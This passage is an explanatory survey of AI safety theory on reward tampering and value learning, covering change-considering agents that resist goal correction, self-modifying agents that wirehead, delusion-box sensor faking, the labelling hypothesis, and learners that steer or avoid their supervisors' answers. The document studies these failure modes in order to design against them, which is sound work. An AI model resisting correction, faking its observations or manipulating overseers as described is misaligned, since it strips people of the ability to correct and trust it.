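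The claims about both variants depend on certain arrows being absent from the diagram, which Everitt and colleagues state as assumptions. If all these assumptions hold, the only incentive a change-considering agent can have regarding its reward function is to preserve it. The code can still change, as long as the new function leads to actions that are equally good by the old function's standard.

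The function must be *private*, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This condition fails if others can read the function and respond to it. An agent might then rewrite its function to convince them it is inclined to cooperate. Suppose a delivery cart brings extra trays only to robots whose programs reward sharing the conveyor. The sorting robot could install such a program to get the trays. If it expects to sort more trays as a result, its present program will give the rewrite a higher score than ordinary work.

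The function must also be *uninformative*, so that the agent can't use it to learn what will happen in the world. Otherwise, a change-considering agent might alter the function to see how the user reacts, because the reaction could reveal something useful. For example, an operator might restore a changed setting at once if they expect a late delivery, but leave it until morning if they expect a quiet night. The robot could change the setting to find out which kind of night to prepare for. A change-ignoring agent has no reason to do this, because it plans as if it will never see later versions of the function.

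Finally, the function must be *state-based*, meaning that it may score the state of the bench but not the program installed in the box. Suppose the present program adds 50 points whenever the box contains the newest version of the software. It would then score a forged update at 50 and sorting trays at 10. The robot would tamper even though it was following the new formula correctly, because its present function assigns value to which function it has later.

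A change-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence its utility function if that function is private and state-based. These conditions depend on the agent's environment as well as its code, and greater intelligence does not make them true. The 2021 paper acknowledges that many real settings will not fully satisfy them and recommends judging the consequences case by case.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

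In the 2016 paper, Everitt and colleagues had already proved related results about agents that can change their own code. At each step, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the policy or utility function it will use next. It can make any modification at any time. This assumption deliberately overstates what a real machine could do, so that a proof of restraint also covers machines with fewer opportunities to modify themselves.

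Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before it, where γ is less than 1. The highest possible total is therefore 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. The theorems compare three ways of calculating a plan's value.

A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. The paper proves that the optimal choice for such an agent is to install a function that always returns 1, because this earns the highest possible total whatever happens in the world. In the paper's example, a generally intelligent agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface, and a bug lets it type a command that sets its own utility to 1. After that, it only has to make sure that nobody restores the old function. In the worst case, it may come to care only about its own survival, but in a milder outcome it could be indifferent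 to people switching it off.

An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function and assumes that its present policy will continue. It gives exactly the same value to two plans that differ only in how the agent modifies itself, so it is indifferent to self-modification. A Mars rover that planned this way might drive into a rock and damage its computer, because it would not account for how the damage would affect its later decisions.

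A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, but it predicts how each modification would change its later actions. The proof assumes that the agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability. A policy that would act badly after any one of them therefore has a strictly lower expected value than the present policy, so an optimal agent would not adopt it. Repeating this argument for each step shows that every policy the agent adopts will act optimally by its original utility function. In the chess example, the agent would predict that a constant utility of 1 would make its later self play worse, so it would leave its function alone.

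The theorem allows harmless changes, such as faster code that behaves just as well. The agent's utility function does not have to penalise self-modification, which helps designers because they would struggle to write a penalty that forbade every harmful change and permitted every useful one. An adopted policy might still act badly in situations that the agent's own choices will never bring about, but this does not affect what the agent does.

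Hibbard had earlier proved that at least one optimal agent would not modify itself. Everitt and colleagues improved on this by showing that all optimal realistic agents make only essentially harmless modifications. For safety, a designer needs to know that no optimal agent of this type will go wrong, which the existence of one well-behaved agent does not guarantee. Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents, which may damage themselves.

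The theorem's consequences are narrower than they may seem. It measures success by the original utility function, so the result that realistic agents do well is nearly true by definition. It assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, whereas a real machine would have to learn this. It also covers only changes to the agent. A realistic chess player whose utility was the reward from the chess program would leave its own utility function intact but might alter the chess program to send a high reward after every move.

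### The cost of protecting a goal

"Realistic agent" is an earlier name for the change-considering agent, which calculates in a way that leads it to protect a wrong goal as firmly as a right one. Suppose the score box mistakenly gives points for trays stacked upside down, and the robot earns 10 points a shift by stacking them that way. The operators plan to install a corrected program before the next shift. The robot predicts that it will then stack the trays properly, which its present program scores at 0. With 20 shifts ahead, it would lose 200 points by its present standard if it accepted the correction. If it could block the update by giving up one shift, it would lose only 10, and the longer its working life, the more it has to gain by resisting.

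The agent would resist other changes for the same reason. If its designers want its utility function to change as it learns, it has an incentive to modify itself to stop learning, because its present function gives a low score to the behaviour that would follow. If they make it sometimes try actions that seem inferior so that it can discover better ones, it may remove that habit, because exploration usually lowers the utility it expects under its present function.

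The change-ignoring agent neither resists correction nor protects its utility function from accidents. Suppose the user has corrected the agent in the grid, and the shortest route to the diamond crosses the Θ_diamond tile. The agent steps on the tile and the number switches to −1, so diamonds now lower its utility. A short detour would have prevented this, but the agent planned as if changing the number would not affect its later actions. Similarly, the warehouse robot would have no more reason to stop a vandal from editing the box than to stop the operator.

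The agent also has no incentive to keep the means of correction working. If it needed wire to repair its gripper, it might take some from the receiver that collects updates. It would gain nothing from silencing the operators, but would have no reason to avoid doing so as a side effect. Everitt and colleagues leave side effects for future work.

The 2016 paper treated indifference to self-modification as a fault, because it can lead to self-damage. By 2021, similar indifference had become a way to make an agent accept correction. The later paper does not recommend one variant for every purpose. The choice depends on whether it matters more that the agent protects its utility function from accidents or that the user can change it. A spacecraft that its operators can rarely contact might need more protection, while an experimental system whose goal is probably wrong should be easier to correct.

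Neither variant improves the function it starts with. A planner that searches many options may find one that a faulty function rates far too highly, and judging by the present function does not prevent that. Judging by the present function can also fail when that function accurately represents uncertainty. The essay *Value learners & wireheading* describes a sandwich-delivery drone that does not know whether its customer is at home or at work and can find out for a small penalty. Its present function rates both destinations equally, so the drone sees no benefit in finding out. To deliver to the right place, it has to take account of the utility function it will have once it knows where the customer is.

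## Theory: pointing at the world instead of the sensors

An observation-utility robot has no reason to rewire the score box, but it will hold a faked picture in front of the camera, because its current program counts 40 trays in the picture and would count only 10 after honest work.

Everitt and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of tampering, in which the agent leaves the reward function alone and corrupts the information the function receives. In one hypothetical case, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and it stops driving. They also give the real case of people building virtual-reality headsets partly to fool their own brains into responding as if they were somewhere more interesting.

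Tampering of this kind is hard even to define. A camera filming a photograph of trays still shows what is in front of it. Everitt and colleagues therefore consider only the features that matter for the task. By their definition, the robot tampers when it breaks the intended link between trays in the camera's image and trays on the bench.

A version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid isolates the problem. The agent sees only the four tiles to its upper right, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. When it steps on a certain tile, a fake diamond appears in its view and stays there wherever the agent goes, like a picture taped to a lens. Adding a fifth fake removes them all. The agent gets the highest reward by filling its view with four fake diamonds and then visiting the goal area, without having to push the real diamond.

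In a causal influence diagram, let A₁ be the robot's first action, C₂ the way the picture depends on the bench after that action, O₂ the picture itself, and R₂ the reward. The path A₁ → C₂ → O₂ → R₂ bypasses the scoring program, so fixing the program leaves the path open. The incentive to fake the picture is weaker if the agent and the reward function share one camera, because the agent would also lose its own view. If the tray-sorting robot had its own camera, it would lose nothing by faking the picture.

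### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau studied the general case with their delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent sends the box a small program. The world produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the result. Initially the program passes each observation through unchanged.

One of Ring and Orseau's four agents is an observation-utility agent in Dewey's sense, with a fixed utility function over its observations. It receives utility once, when its observations show that it has reached a goal, and each step of delay halves the value. Suppose the real task takes *n* steps, but the shortest series of observations that satisfies the function takes only *k*. Doing the task is then worth 2⁻ⁿ. If the agent assigns probability *p* to a delusion box being available, faking the observations is worth at least *p* ×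 2⁻ᵏ. The agent therefore uses the box once *p* exceeds 2ᵏ⁻ⁿ. For a ten-step task that three faked observations could imitate, the threshold is 1/128. Ring and Orseau present this as an argument rather than a full proof.

The reward-seeking agent can keep observing the world because it only needs to overwrite its reward. The goal-seeking agent has to replace the observations themselves, so it can no longer see the world. If something outside could damage its code while it can't see, it may try to make itself safe before using the box, perhaps by hiding or removing threats. The knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself.

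### Scoring beliefs instead of pictures

A utility function defined over the whole history of actions and observations could take into account that the robot raised a photograph to the lens. Everitt and colleagues point out that if some fixed policy reliably does the task, then a history-based function exists that rewards only that policy. In the grid, it would reward the agent for taking one step up and one step right and then stopping. But a designer who knew the right moves could program them directly, without a reward.

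Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) proposes a more practical answer, applying the utility function to the agent's model of the world. A planning agent can keep a *belief state*, a summary of its past actions and observations that it uses to predict what it will observe next. The belief state might be a list of probabilities for the possible states of the bench, or the internal numbers of a neural network that carries information from one step to the next. Under this proposal, observations matter only as evidence that keeps the beliefs accurate.

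A robot that holds up a faked picture has that action in its history, so it can predict seeing a picture with 40 trays and still believe that the bench is empty.

| Plan | Score from the predicted picture | Score from the predicted belief about the bench |
|---|---|---|
| Do the work | 10 | 10 |
| Rewire the box | 0 | 0 |
| Fake the camera picture | 40 | 0 |
| Persuade the supervisor that empty trays are fine | 3 | 3 |

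Everitt and colleagues attach two conditions to this result. One is that the utility function must read the belief state correctly. Otherwise the agent can seek out belief states that the function misreads, just as it sought out misleading pictures. If the robot's model stored "tray" and "photograph of a tray" in nearly the same way, a carelessly written function might count both as trays.

The beliefs must also track progress on the task. A belief state can't contain more information than the history behind it, and training a model to predict observations doesn't require it to represent anything that will never affect an observation. The grid meets this condition. The agent sees the real diamond before it adds any fakes, and it can clear its view later, so predicting well requires remembering where the diamond is. If the tray robot dropped its trays into a sealed chute and nobody ever looked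 inside, its model could predict every future picture without recording whether the trays were sorted. A designer can reduce this problem by giving reward only when the history clearly shows that the task is complete, which gives the agent an incentive to look.

Hibbard acknowledged that his proposal needs an accurate model, but he did not think this was a special weakness, since an agent with a bad model will suffer simpler disasters than wireheading. His example is someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. This reply works for models that predict badly, but it doesn't cover a model that predicts well and stores its beliefs in a form that the utility function misreads.

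### When the world model changes

If the utility function scores the model's beliefs instead of pictures, the goal depends on how the model stores those beliefs. Suppose the model represents a tray with two numbers, the probability that it is sorted and the probability that it is not, in that order. The utility function multiplies the first number by ten. If the robot is 90 per cent sure that it has sorted the tray, its belief state is (0.9, 0.1) and it scores 9. Engineers then retrain the model, and the new version stores the two numbers in the opposite order. The same belief about the same tray is now stored as (0.1, 0.9) and scores 1, so the robot now scores higher by leaving trays unsorted.

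A change-considering agent may therefore have an incentive to preserve its world model as well as its utility function, or to adjust the function to match a new model. A change-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence its later models if the utility function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Someone else would then have to adjust the function to match each new model.

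### Three ways to teach a machine to build bridges

*Stable Pointers to Value II* considers how a machine could learn such a goal from examples. Demski imagines a system that should learn to build bridges and compares three ways to teach it.

The simplest approach is to train a classifier on observations, using recordings of successful bridge-building and of other things. An agent that maximises the classifier's output could get a high score by playing a film of bridge-building to its own camera. The designer can add recordings of someone putting a television in front of the lens and label them as failures, but such a list will be as incomplete as a list of penalties for tampering with the score box.

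Demski calls the next approach *model-utility learning*. One part of the system learns a model of the world and is trained only to predict well. A separate classifier learns from labelled examples which states of that model count as building a bridge. If the agent later thinks of a new way to fool its camera, the classifier should reject it because the model contains no bridge. When the world model changes, the designer can remedy the reversed numbers by keeping the original examples and retraining the classifier on the new model's representation of them.

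The last approach, *human hypothesis evaluation*, keeps the world model and the classifier but has people judge both the recorded examples and the system's hypotheses about the goal. Demski proposed it because he thinks model-utility learning has a fault that no choice of examples can fix.

### The labelling hypothesis

Somebody has to label the training examples, and a good enough world model will include that fact. The classifier can therefore consider two hypotheses about what the positive examples have in common:

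- *The intended concept:* someone is building a bridge.
- *The labelling hypothesis:* this is one of the situations that people recorded for this system and labelled as bridge-building.

Demski stresses that the labelling hypothesis refers to the particular physical events in which people labelled this system's examples, not to "whatever people would label as a bridge".

The labelling hypothesis fits the training data perfectly because it describes how the labels came about. The intended concept fits only where the labellers were correct. If they label a thousand situations and make ten mistakes, the intended concept matches 990 of the labels and the labelling hypothesis matches all thousand.

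A designer can't separate the two hypotheses by adding an example to the data, because doing so always changes the facts that the labelling hypothesis refers to so that the hypothesis fits. A situation that satisfies the labelling hypothesis but contains no bridge must already have a positive label, so the designer can't also give it a negative one. A real bridge that nobody has labelled satisfies the labelling hypothesis as soon as the designer adds it to the data with a positive label.

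In the discussion under the post, a reader compared the problem to a machine that learns to play the piano in a green room and concludes that the greenness is part of playing. A designer could correct that ordinary accident of training by moving the piano to a blue room, but no training example can correct the labelling problem, because every one has a label.

An agent that acted on the labelling hypothesis would try to cause the kind of event that put examples into its training set, whether or not anyone got a bridge. Another reader described a close variant, in which the machine learns the category "things that cause a person to include them among the examples". It might then create stimuli that would overwhelm a human brain, even if no human was left alive to see them.

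The argument shows that the data can't rule out the labelling hypothesis, but it doesn't show that a trained network would adopt it. That hypothesis requires a model of labellers and records as well as of rivers and steel. A learner with a strong enough preference for the intended kind of explanation might never adopt it. Demski later suggested such a preference as one possible remedy, along with feedback on how the system thinks as well as on its answers. Without either, the designer is relying on the network's learning biases to favour the intended hypothesis, and can't use more labels of the same kind to check whether they did.

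### Made-up cases

Human hypothesis evaluation could separate the two hypotheses by asking people about situations that never happened. The system might describe a world in which a crew is building a bridge over a river and nobody is training a machine or labelling anything. A person in the real world would then say whether this is bridge-building.

| Situation | Intended concept | Labelling hypothesis | Person's label |
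|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded bridge-building | yes | yes | yes |
| Recorded film of a bridge on a television | no | no | no |
| Recorded scaffolding, mislabelled as a bridge | no | yes | yes |
| Imagined bridge in a world without labellers | yes | no | yes |

The last row is the first evidence against the labelling hypothesis. It counts against the hypothesis because the person's answer comes from outside the imagined world, while the classifier has to judge that world by its contents, which include a bridge but no labels. If the classifier could also use facts about the real world, all four rows would fit a revised hypothesis, "situations, real or imagined, that this system's labellers accepted".

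The method requires the system to translate part of its world model into terms a person can understand. The system has to construct a state of that model that contains a bridge and no labellers, describe it to a person, and attach the person's answer to the state rather than to the description. If the person approves a bridge because the description omits that it is made of ice and the month is June, the system learns that such bridges are fine. A rendered image would not solve this, because the person would then be judging a picture, much as the score box does. Demski calls the problem of explaining a machine's learned models to people a Pandora's box of its own. A machine that writes the descriptions may also influence the answers.

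### The pointers problem

Some things people care about may not correspond to anything in the machine's model. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) argues that this is the main conceptual obstacle to making AI systems do what people want. He took the problem's name from Demski's posts.

Wentworth represents a person as an ideal reasoner who has a model of the world and picks the actions with the highest expected utility. Most variables in the model are *latent*, meaning the person infers them instead of observing them. For example, the eye receives light, and the person infers trees, cars and other people from it. Human values concern these inferred things themselves, not the person's estimates of them. Someone who wants a missing friend to be happy wants the friend to be happy even if no news ever arrives.

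This causes trouble for an AI that learns values by asking people. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Some of these worlds contain ongoing mass killings, but the person notices only when the pictures include news reports of the graves. The AI may conclude that the person wants such killings kept out of the news. It has learned the person's estimate of how good each world is, including the errors in that estimate. Learning from behaviour is no better, because people's choices reveal little about how they value things those choices cannot affect.

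The obvious repair, optimising the real values of the latent variables instead of the person's estimates, is difficult because latent variables are part of somebody's model. Wentworth asks what a machine should do for a person who wants ghosts to be happy, if there are no ghosts. If the machine adopts the person's model, it will make the person's mistakes about the world. If it uses its own better model, what the person values may not be defined there. The pointers problem is to define what it means for variables in the world, or in another model, to correspond to the latent variables in the person's model, and to find which ones do, if any.

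A machine that knows what people mean by "bridge" still needs a design that makes that meaning its goal. The labelling hypothesis shows how training can leave the goal undetermined even when the model contains the right concept.

### Depression and ghosts

*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) separates the mismatch between models from several related problems, such as people's inability to evaluate complicated options and the danger that a machine will manipulate them. Its main example is depression, which people talk about as one hidden condition that causes many symptoms. Many psychologists instead think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce one another. Suppose people who can grasp only the simple picture ask a machine to get rid of depression, and the machine's model contains all the separate phenomena but no variable called "depression". The machine should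 not just convince them that depression has gone, and it would do poor work if it relied on their simple picture.

Wentworth favours translation, in which the machine finds the best match between the two models and serves the translated values. Demski objects that there may be no good match, in which case the machine should fail gracefully instead of using the least bad one. He would start from people's own beliefs. People can believe that someone else tracks a thing better than they do, as a patient may trust an outstanding psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed they are. He proposes that the machine use models that people believe track what they care about. Its estimates should follow the truth as people conceive of it, because a machine that only had to agree with people's own estimates could succeed by deceiving them.

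The ghost example needs more detail to be troubling, because a person who learns that there are no ghosts could stop worrying about them. Demski therefore imagines someone who values honesty, diligence and family loyalty and explains these values as the wishes of ancestral ghosts. On learning the truth, this person might keep all these values without the explanation, drop every value that depended on it, or keep only some. They might not trust their own first reaction, and a machine that took that reaction as their real values would be making a philosophical decision for them. A critic in the discussion replied that few of a person's values depend on any one such belief, so most people would go on protecting their families much as before. That makes the extreme case less likely, but the machine still has no rule for the values that do depend on the belief.

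### When two models must share a concept

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves conditions that guarantee a translation between two models. Alice and Bob are ideal reasoners who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's variables must account for everything the two observations have in common, so that once the variables are known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. This condition is called *mediation*. Alice's variable is a *natural latent* if it also satisfies *redundancy*, which means either observation alone is enough to determine its value.

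Temperature is an example. When a gas has settled to an even temperature, Alice can work out that temperature from either of two well-separated portions. Once she knows it, she can learn nothing more about one portion from the detailed motion of molecules in the other.

By the theorem, Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variables he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. A natural latent can be read from either observation, so it is information the two share. All shared information passes through Bob's variables, so they must determine Alice's. For the converse, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, or X₂. Alice can rely on a translation in both cases only if each observation determines her variable, which is the redundancy condition. The result also holds approximately. If each observation leaves only a little uncertainty about Alice's variable,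 so do Bob's variables.

If Alice is a person and Bob is a machine, the theorem gives a partial answer to the pointers problem. A human concept that is a natural latent can be recovered from the machine's model, however strange that model is. The happiness of ghosts would not qualify, because no observation reveals it. Depression probably wouldn't either, because poor sleep alone does not establish it, and if the symptoms cause one another, they remain correlated even after the diagnosis is known.

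Natural latents do not exist for every set of observations, and the theorem requires the two agents to make the same predictions about the observations in question, though not about everything else. Wentworth and Lorell point to signs that minds often converge in practice: babies learn words from a handful of examples, and engineers have successfully merged separately trained neural networks. This makes shared concepts more plausible in trained systems, but the proof covers only ideal reasoners. It also shows that a translation exists without providing a way to find it or to make the machine pursue the translated concept. A machine whose model contains the concept "bridge" may still have learned the labelling hypothesis as its goal.

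Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) approaches the same question by looking at how a mind organises information. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) compares it to natural latents, since both theories try to explain how a reasoner should posit latent variables. His follow-up, *Condensation and Relevance* (2026), compares one part of the theory to a library's card catalogue, which shows which books to fetch for a given situation. The hope is that, under some further assumptions, two agents who agree on some objective observations, such as the readings of scientific instruments, will also share many abstract concepts. A better model might drop some concepts altogether, such as ghosts. Demski's 2021 post leaves it to people's own standards to determine what should replace them.

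## Theory: learning values from people who can be manipulated

A robot may have the right concept of a sorted tray in its world model and still not know how strictly its operators want the trays sorted. It can ask the supervisor, but it can also influence the supervisor, so a designer has to decide what the robot should conclude from an answer it helped to produce.

### Dewey's value learner

*Learning What to Value* proposed a rule for an agent that is unsure which utility function is the right one. Let *h* be a complete history, meaning everything the agent will have done and observed by the end of its working life. The agent takes the action *a* that maximises

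Σₕ P₁(h | a) × Σᵤ P₂(u | h) × u(h).

The distribution P₁ gives the probability of each history if the agent takes action *a*, given everything that has happened so far. The distribution P₂ gives the probability that the utility function *u* is the right one if the history turns out to be *h*. The inner sum is the average utility of a history across the candidate functions, and the outer sum averages this over the histories that might follow the action.

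The designer writes a rule, P₂, into the agent to determine what counts as evidence about values. P₂ takes the whole history as input, including answers the agent has not yet heard, so the agent can account for the benefit of finding out what people want. The sandwich drone could not do this because it judged everything by its present function.

The essay *Value learners & wireheading* points out that *u* and P₂ both depend only on the history, so the inner sum is itself one fixed utility function over histories. A value learner is therefore an observation-utility agent in Dewey's sense, with a complicated utility function, and it will exploit a mistake in P₂ as readily as a mistake in any other utility function.

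### Steering the answer

Suppose the tray-sorting robot considers two utility functions, one strict and one loose, equally likely. In this example with invented numbers, strict sorting scores 10 under the strict function and 0 under the loose one, while loose sorting scores 40 under the loose function and 0 under the strict one. If the robot never asks, its best choice is loose sorting, with an expected score of 0.5 × 40 = 20.

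If the agent asks honestly, it will hear "strict" half the time and earn 10, and "loose" the other half and earn 40, so its expected score is 25. It could instead talk the supervisor into answering "loose" whatever the supervisor wants.

| Plan | Expected score if P₂ takes every answer as true | Expected score if P₂ treats a steered answer as no evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sort loosely without asking | 20 | 20 |
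| Ask honestly, then follow the answer | 25 | 25 |
| Steer the answer to "loose", then sort loosely | 40 | 20 |

Whether the hard problem of wireheading arises here depends on P₂. If P₂ gives a steered answer from the supervisor the same weight as an unsteered one, the robot gains 15 points by steering the later answer, without touching the score box or its own code. If P₂ gives a steered answer no weight as evidence of the supervisor's wishes, the two functions remain equally likely afterwards, so steering earns the robot no more than not asking.

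The face-value robot holds inconsistent beliefs. Under P₁, the supervisor will say "loose" whichever function is right, but under P₂, the same answer is proof of the loose function. Dewey noted that an agent cannot deliberately make one utility function more probable if its distribution over them is well behaved. But a designer can guarantee such a distribution only by getting P₂ right for every way of influencing a person.

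*Value learners & wireheading* suggests testing such designs by supposing that the AI has a magic button that rewrites human brains. If pressing it would raise the AI's expected utility, the design has a problem, even if the AI's only job is to flag handwritten nines. The face-value robot fails this test because it would press the button.

Real influence could be much less conspicuous. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) lists methods such as choosing whom to ask, waiting until they are tired, or using leading questions. An agent could also exploit the trolley problem, in which people react differently to diverting a train so that it kills one person than to pushing someone in front of it. The two cases are formally similar, so an agent that has to generalise from people's answers could present whichever case leads to the rule it prefers.

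### Cake or death

Armstrong shows two ways value learning can go wrong, using an agent that can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. The agent thinks it equally likely that cakes are good and that deaths are good, and it can ask which is true before it acts. If cakes are good, each cake is worth one point and each death is worth nothing, and the reverse if deaths are good.

In the *naive* version of the problem, the agent judges what it will do later by its present, evenly divided values. If it asks, it has an even chance of baking a cake, worth 0.5 by those values, or causing three deaths, worth 1.5, for an average of 1. Causing three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask. An agent that judges each outcome by the values it will hold after the answer expects 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2 from asking, so it asks.

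That agent also fails the *sophisticated* version. Suppose it has worked out from earlier observations that the answer will be "cake". Asking is now worth 1, because it will bake one cake and value it fully. Not asking is still worth 1.5, because the agent's values stay evenly divided until somebody gives the answer. So it prefers not to ask, even though it already knows what the answer will be. If it could make three cakes but cause only one death, it would want to hear the answer "cake" and would give up some utility to get it.

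Armstrong's remedy applies a rule from probability theory to beliefs about values. Under this rule, a consistent reasoner can't expect evidence to shift a belief in a particular direction, because the average of its possible later probabilities has to equal its present one. Armstrong calls the condition for values *conservation of expected ethics*. In the warehouse, an honest question moves the probability of the loose function from 0.5 to either 0 or 1, with equal chances, so the average stays at 0.5. Steering always moves it to 1, which breaks the condition.

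This condition still misses a case. Suppose the agent will soon learn whether cakes or deaths are the easy option, meaning the one it can make three of. It also expects a reliable source to tell it that the hard option is the right one. Hearing this would lower its expected score from 1.5 to 1, so it avoids the source. Yet the probability that cakes are good averages 0.5 whatever the agent does, because the situation is symmetrical. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any fact, such as that cakes are easy. An agent that meets this stronger condition already believes that deaths are right if cakes are easy, so it gains nothing by avoiding the source.

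### Rigging and influence

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, turned these ideas into a general theory of agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy can change which reward function it expects to end up with, averaged over the possibilities. Otherwise it is *unriggable*. A process is *uninfluenceable* if all it does is uncover facts about the environment that settle the reward function. Then, for some fixed rule linking each possible environment *e* to a reward function R,

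P(R | h) = Σₑ P(R | e) × P(e | h).

The agent's actions affect which history it sees, and so how much it learns about *e*, but not what *e* is.

In the paper's example, a child is choosing between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor, and will accept the answer of whichever parent it asks. Banking is the easier way to earn reward, 10 points against 1. The same learning rule can fall into any of the three classes, depending on what the child believes about its parents:

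- If the child knows that its parents agree but not on which career, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the process is unriggable but influenceable. The child can't make "banker" more likely, but where the parents disagree, its choice of parent decides its career.
- If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", the process is riggable, and the child chooses its own reward function by choosing whom to ask.

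An unriggable learning process can still be manipulated. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally wants its own side to win. Before the toss, it can swap the goals assigned to the two results. Each goal still has probability one half, but the agent now always wants its own side to lose, which is much easier to arrange.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable and that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process leads to the same best behaviour as some uninfluenceable one. The equivalent uninfluenceable process may learn strange reward functions. In the paper's version for the child with independent parents, an environment in which both say "banker" corresponds to one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function. The theorem is therefore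 compatible with the chess example, since it does not guarantee that anyone would want the functions the agent learns.

A riggable learning process can lead an agent to sacrifice reward needlessly. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's score by one point, whichever career is right, and the child knows that she will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child asks its mother and scores 10 − 1 = 9, because asking its father would score only 1. Yet asking the mother is the worse choice under both the banker function and the doctor function. Armstrong and colleagues show that for every riggable process, there is some relabelling of the reward functions that makes the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty under all the functions it might learn.

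### Treating values as a hidden fact

*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL), which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, models a person and a machine as partners in a game. Both try to maximise the person's reward function, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine learns about it from what the person does.

Everitt and colleagues classify CIRL as *direct learning*. In their diagram, the reward depends on the state of the world and on the intended reward function, which no action can alter. The person's answers and corrections affect the reward only through the machine's own later choices, so the only incentive the machine can have to influence them is to make them more informative. This result relies on much the same assumptions as the one for observation-utility agents, but applied to the person's data instead of the installed function.

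In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, where the user can correct a faulty reward function, a direct learner that knows the user is trustworthy goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. The direct learner has a reason to visit the user's tile, whereas the change-ignoring agent crossed it only because a wall sent it that way. The direct learner would not update on corrections from an untrustworthy source if someone added one to the grid.

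All this depends on the machine having a correct model of human error, called a *likelihood*, which gives the probability that a person would give each answer under each possible reward function. The machine never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn this model from its own data, and the designer has to specify it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest deriving it from the assumption that people are *Boltzmann rational*, meaning that they choose better options more often but sometimes make mistakes. Everitt and colleagues object that this assumption does not describe data the machine has tampered with. A supervisor the machine has manipulated may make different kinds of errors.

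In the tray example, whether the robot obeys depends on the likelihood it is given. Suppose the designer tells the robot that the supervisor names the right function with probability *q*. If the supervisor says "strict", strict sorting is worth 10*q* and loose sorting is worth 40(1 − *q*), so the robot obeys only if *q* is above 0.8. If the designer sets *q* at 0.7, the robot has no reason to ask and sorts loosely whatever the supervisor says, even if the supervisor is never wrong. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), which Everitt and colleagues cite on this point, concerns the same danger that a machine with a misspecified model will disregard correction.

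Too much trust causes the opposite failure. If the designer sets *q* at 0.99 and the robot applies this value even to answers it has steered, steering the supervisor to answer "loose" is worth 0.99 × 40 = 39.6, so the robot again has a reason to manipulate.

### Counterfactual reward functions

Designers can also make learning uninfluenceable without modelling human error. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an agent told to maximise whatever reward function is written in an envelope. If the instruction refers to what the envelope contained an hour ago, the agent can no longer affect it. If it refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the contents itself. But if it refers to what someone would have written in the envelope had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing a message, because its message is no evidence of what the envelope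 would otherwise have contained.

In general, the designer picks a fixed *safe policy* that should have little influence on people, such as going to the user and waiting. The agent maximises the reward function the user would have given it if it had followed that policy. It can infer this reward function by learning how users respond to what happens around them, provided they would respond by the same rules if the agent followed the safe policy.

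Suppose the safe policy in the rocks-and-diamonds grid is to go to the user and stay there, and the agent has learned, through exploration, how the user corrects the reward function. The agent predicts that the safe policy would have led to a function that rewards diamonds, so it gathers diamonds without having to visit the user first.

Armstrong and colleagues compared a counterfactual agent with a standard learner on a four-by-three grid version of the parents example. Money and a stethoscope each lie one step from the start, in different directions, and the agent loses 0.1 points with each step. The counterfactual agent's safe policy goes straight to the mother, so her answer counts as correct. The researchers trained both agents with Q-learning and repeated each run 1,000 times.

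| What the agent believes about the parents | Standard learner | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money: 9.5 | Takes the money at once: 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money: 4.9 by its own count, −0.1 by the correct function | Takes the stethoscope: 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer: 5.2 by its own count, 2.45 by the correct function | Asks the mother: 5.0 |
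| Parents agree, but the agent doesn't know on what | Asks the father: 5.2 | Asks the father: 5.2 |

The standard learner wastes steps asking a question when it already knows the answer, and avoids asking when the answer would be inconvenient. Armstrong had derived these behaviours for cake and death, and here an ordinary learning algorithm learned them in a small world. But the programmers had built the flawed learning rule into the agent's reward, so the result doesn't show how often a network trained another way would acquire such a rule.

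Counterfactual agents may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the safe policy. For example, the warehouse robot's safe policy might be to stand still, and the supervisor might learn only by watching the robot work that loose sorting breaks the trays. The supervisor would not have given the new instruction if the robot had stood still, so the robot may disregard it.

More broadly, protecting the learning process conflicts with leaving people in charge of it. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal rigorously in advance. Everitt and colleagues suggest an agent that learns in an uninfluenceable way but plans as if nobody will ever change how it learns. It would have no reason to stop its users from replacing a faulty learning process. As a last resort,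 the users could install one that always returns the current reward function.

### Getting information by unwelcome means

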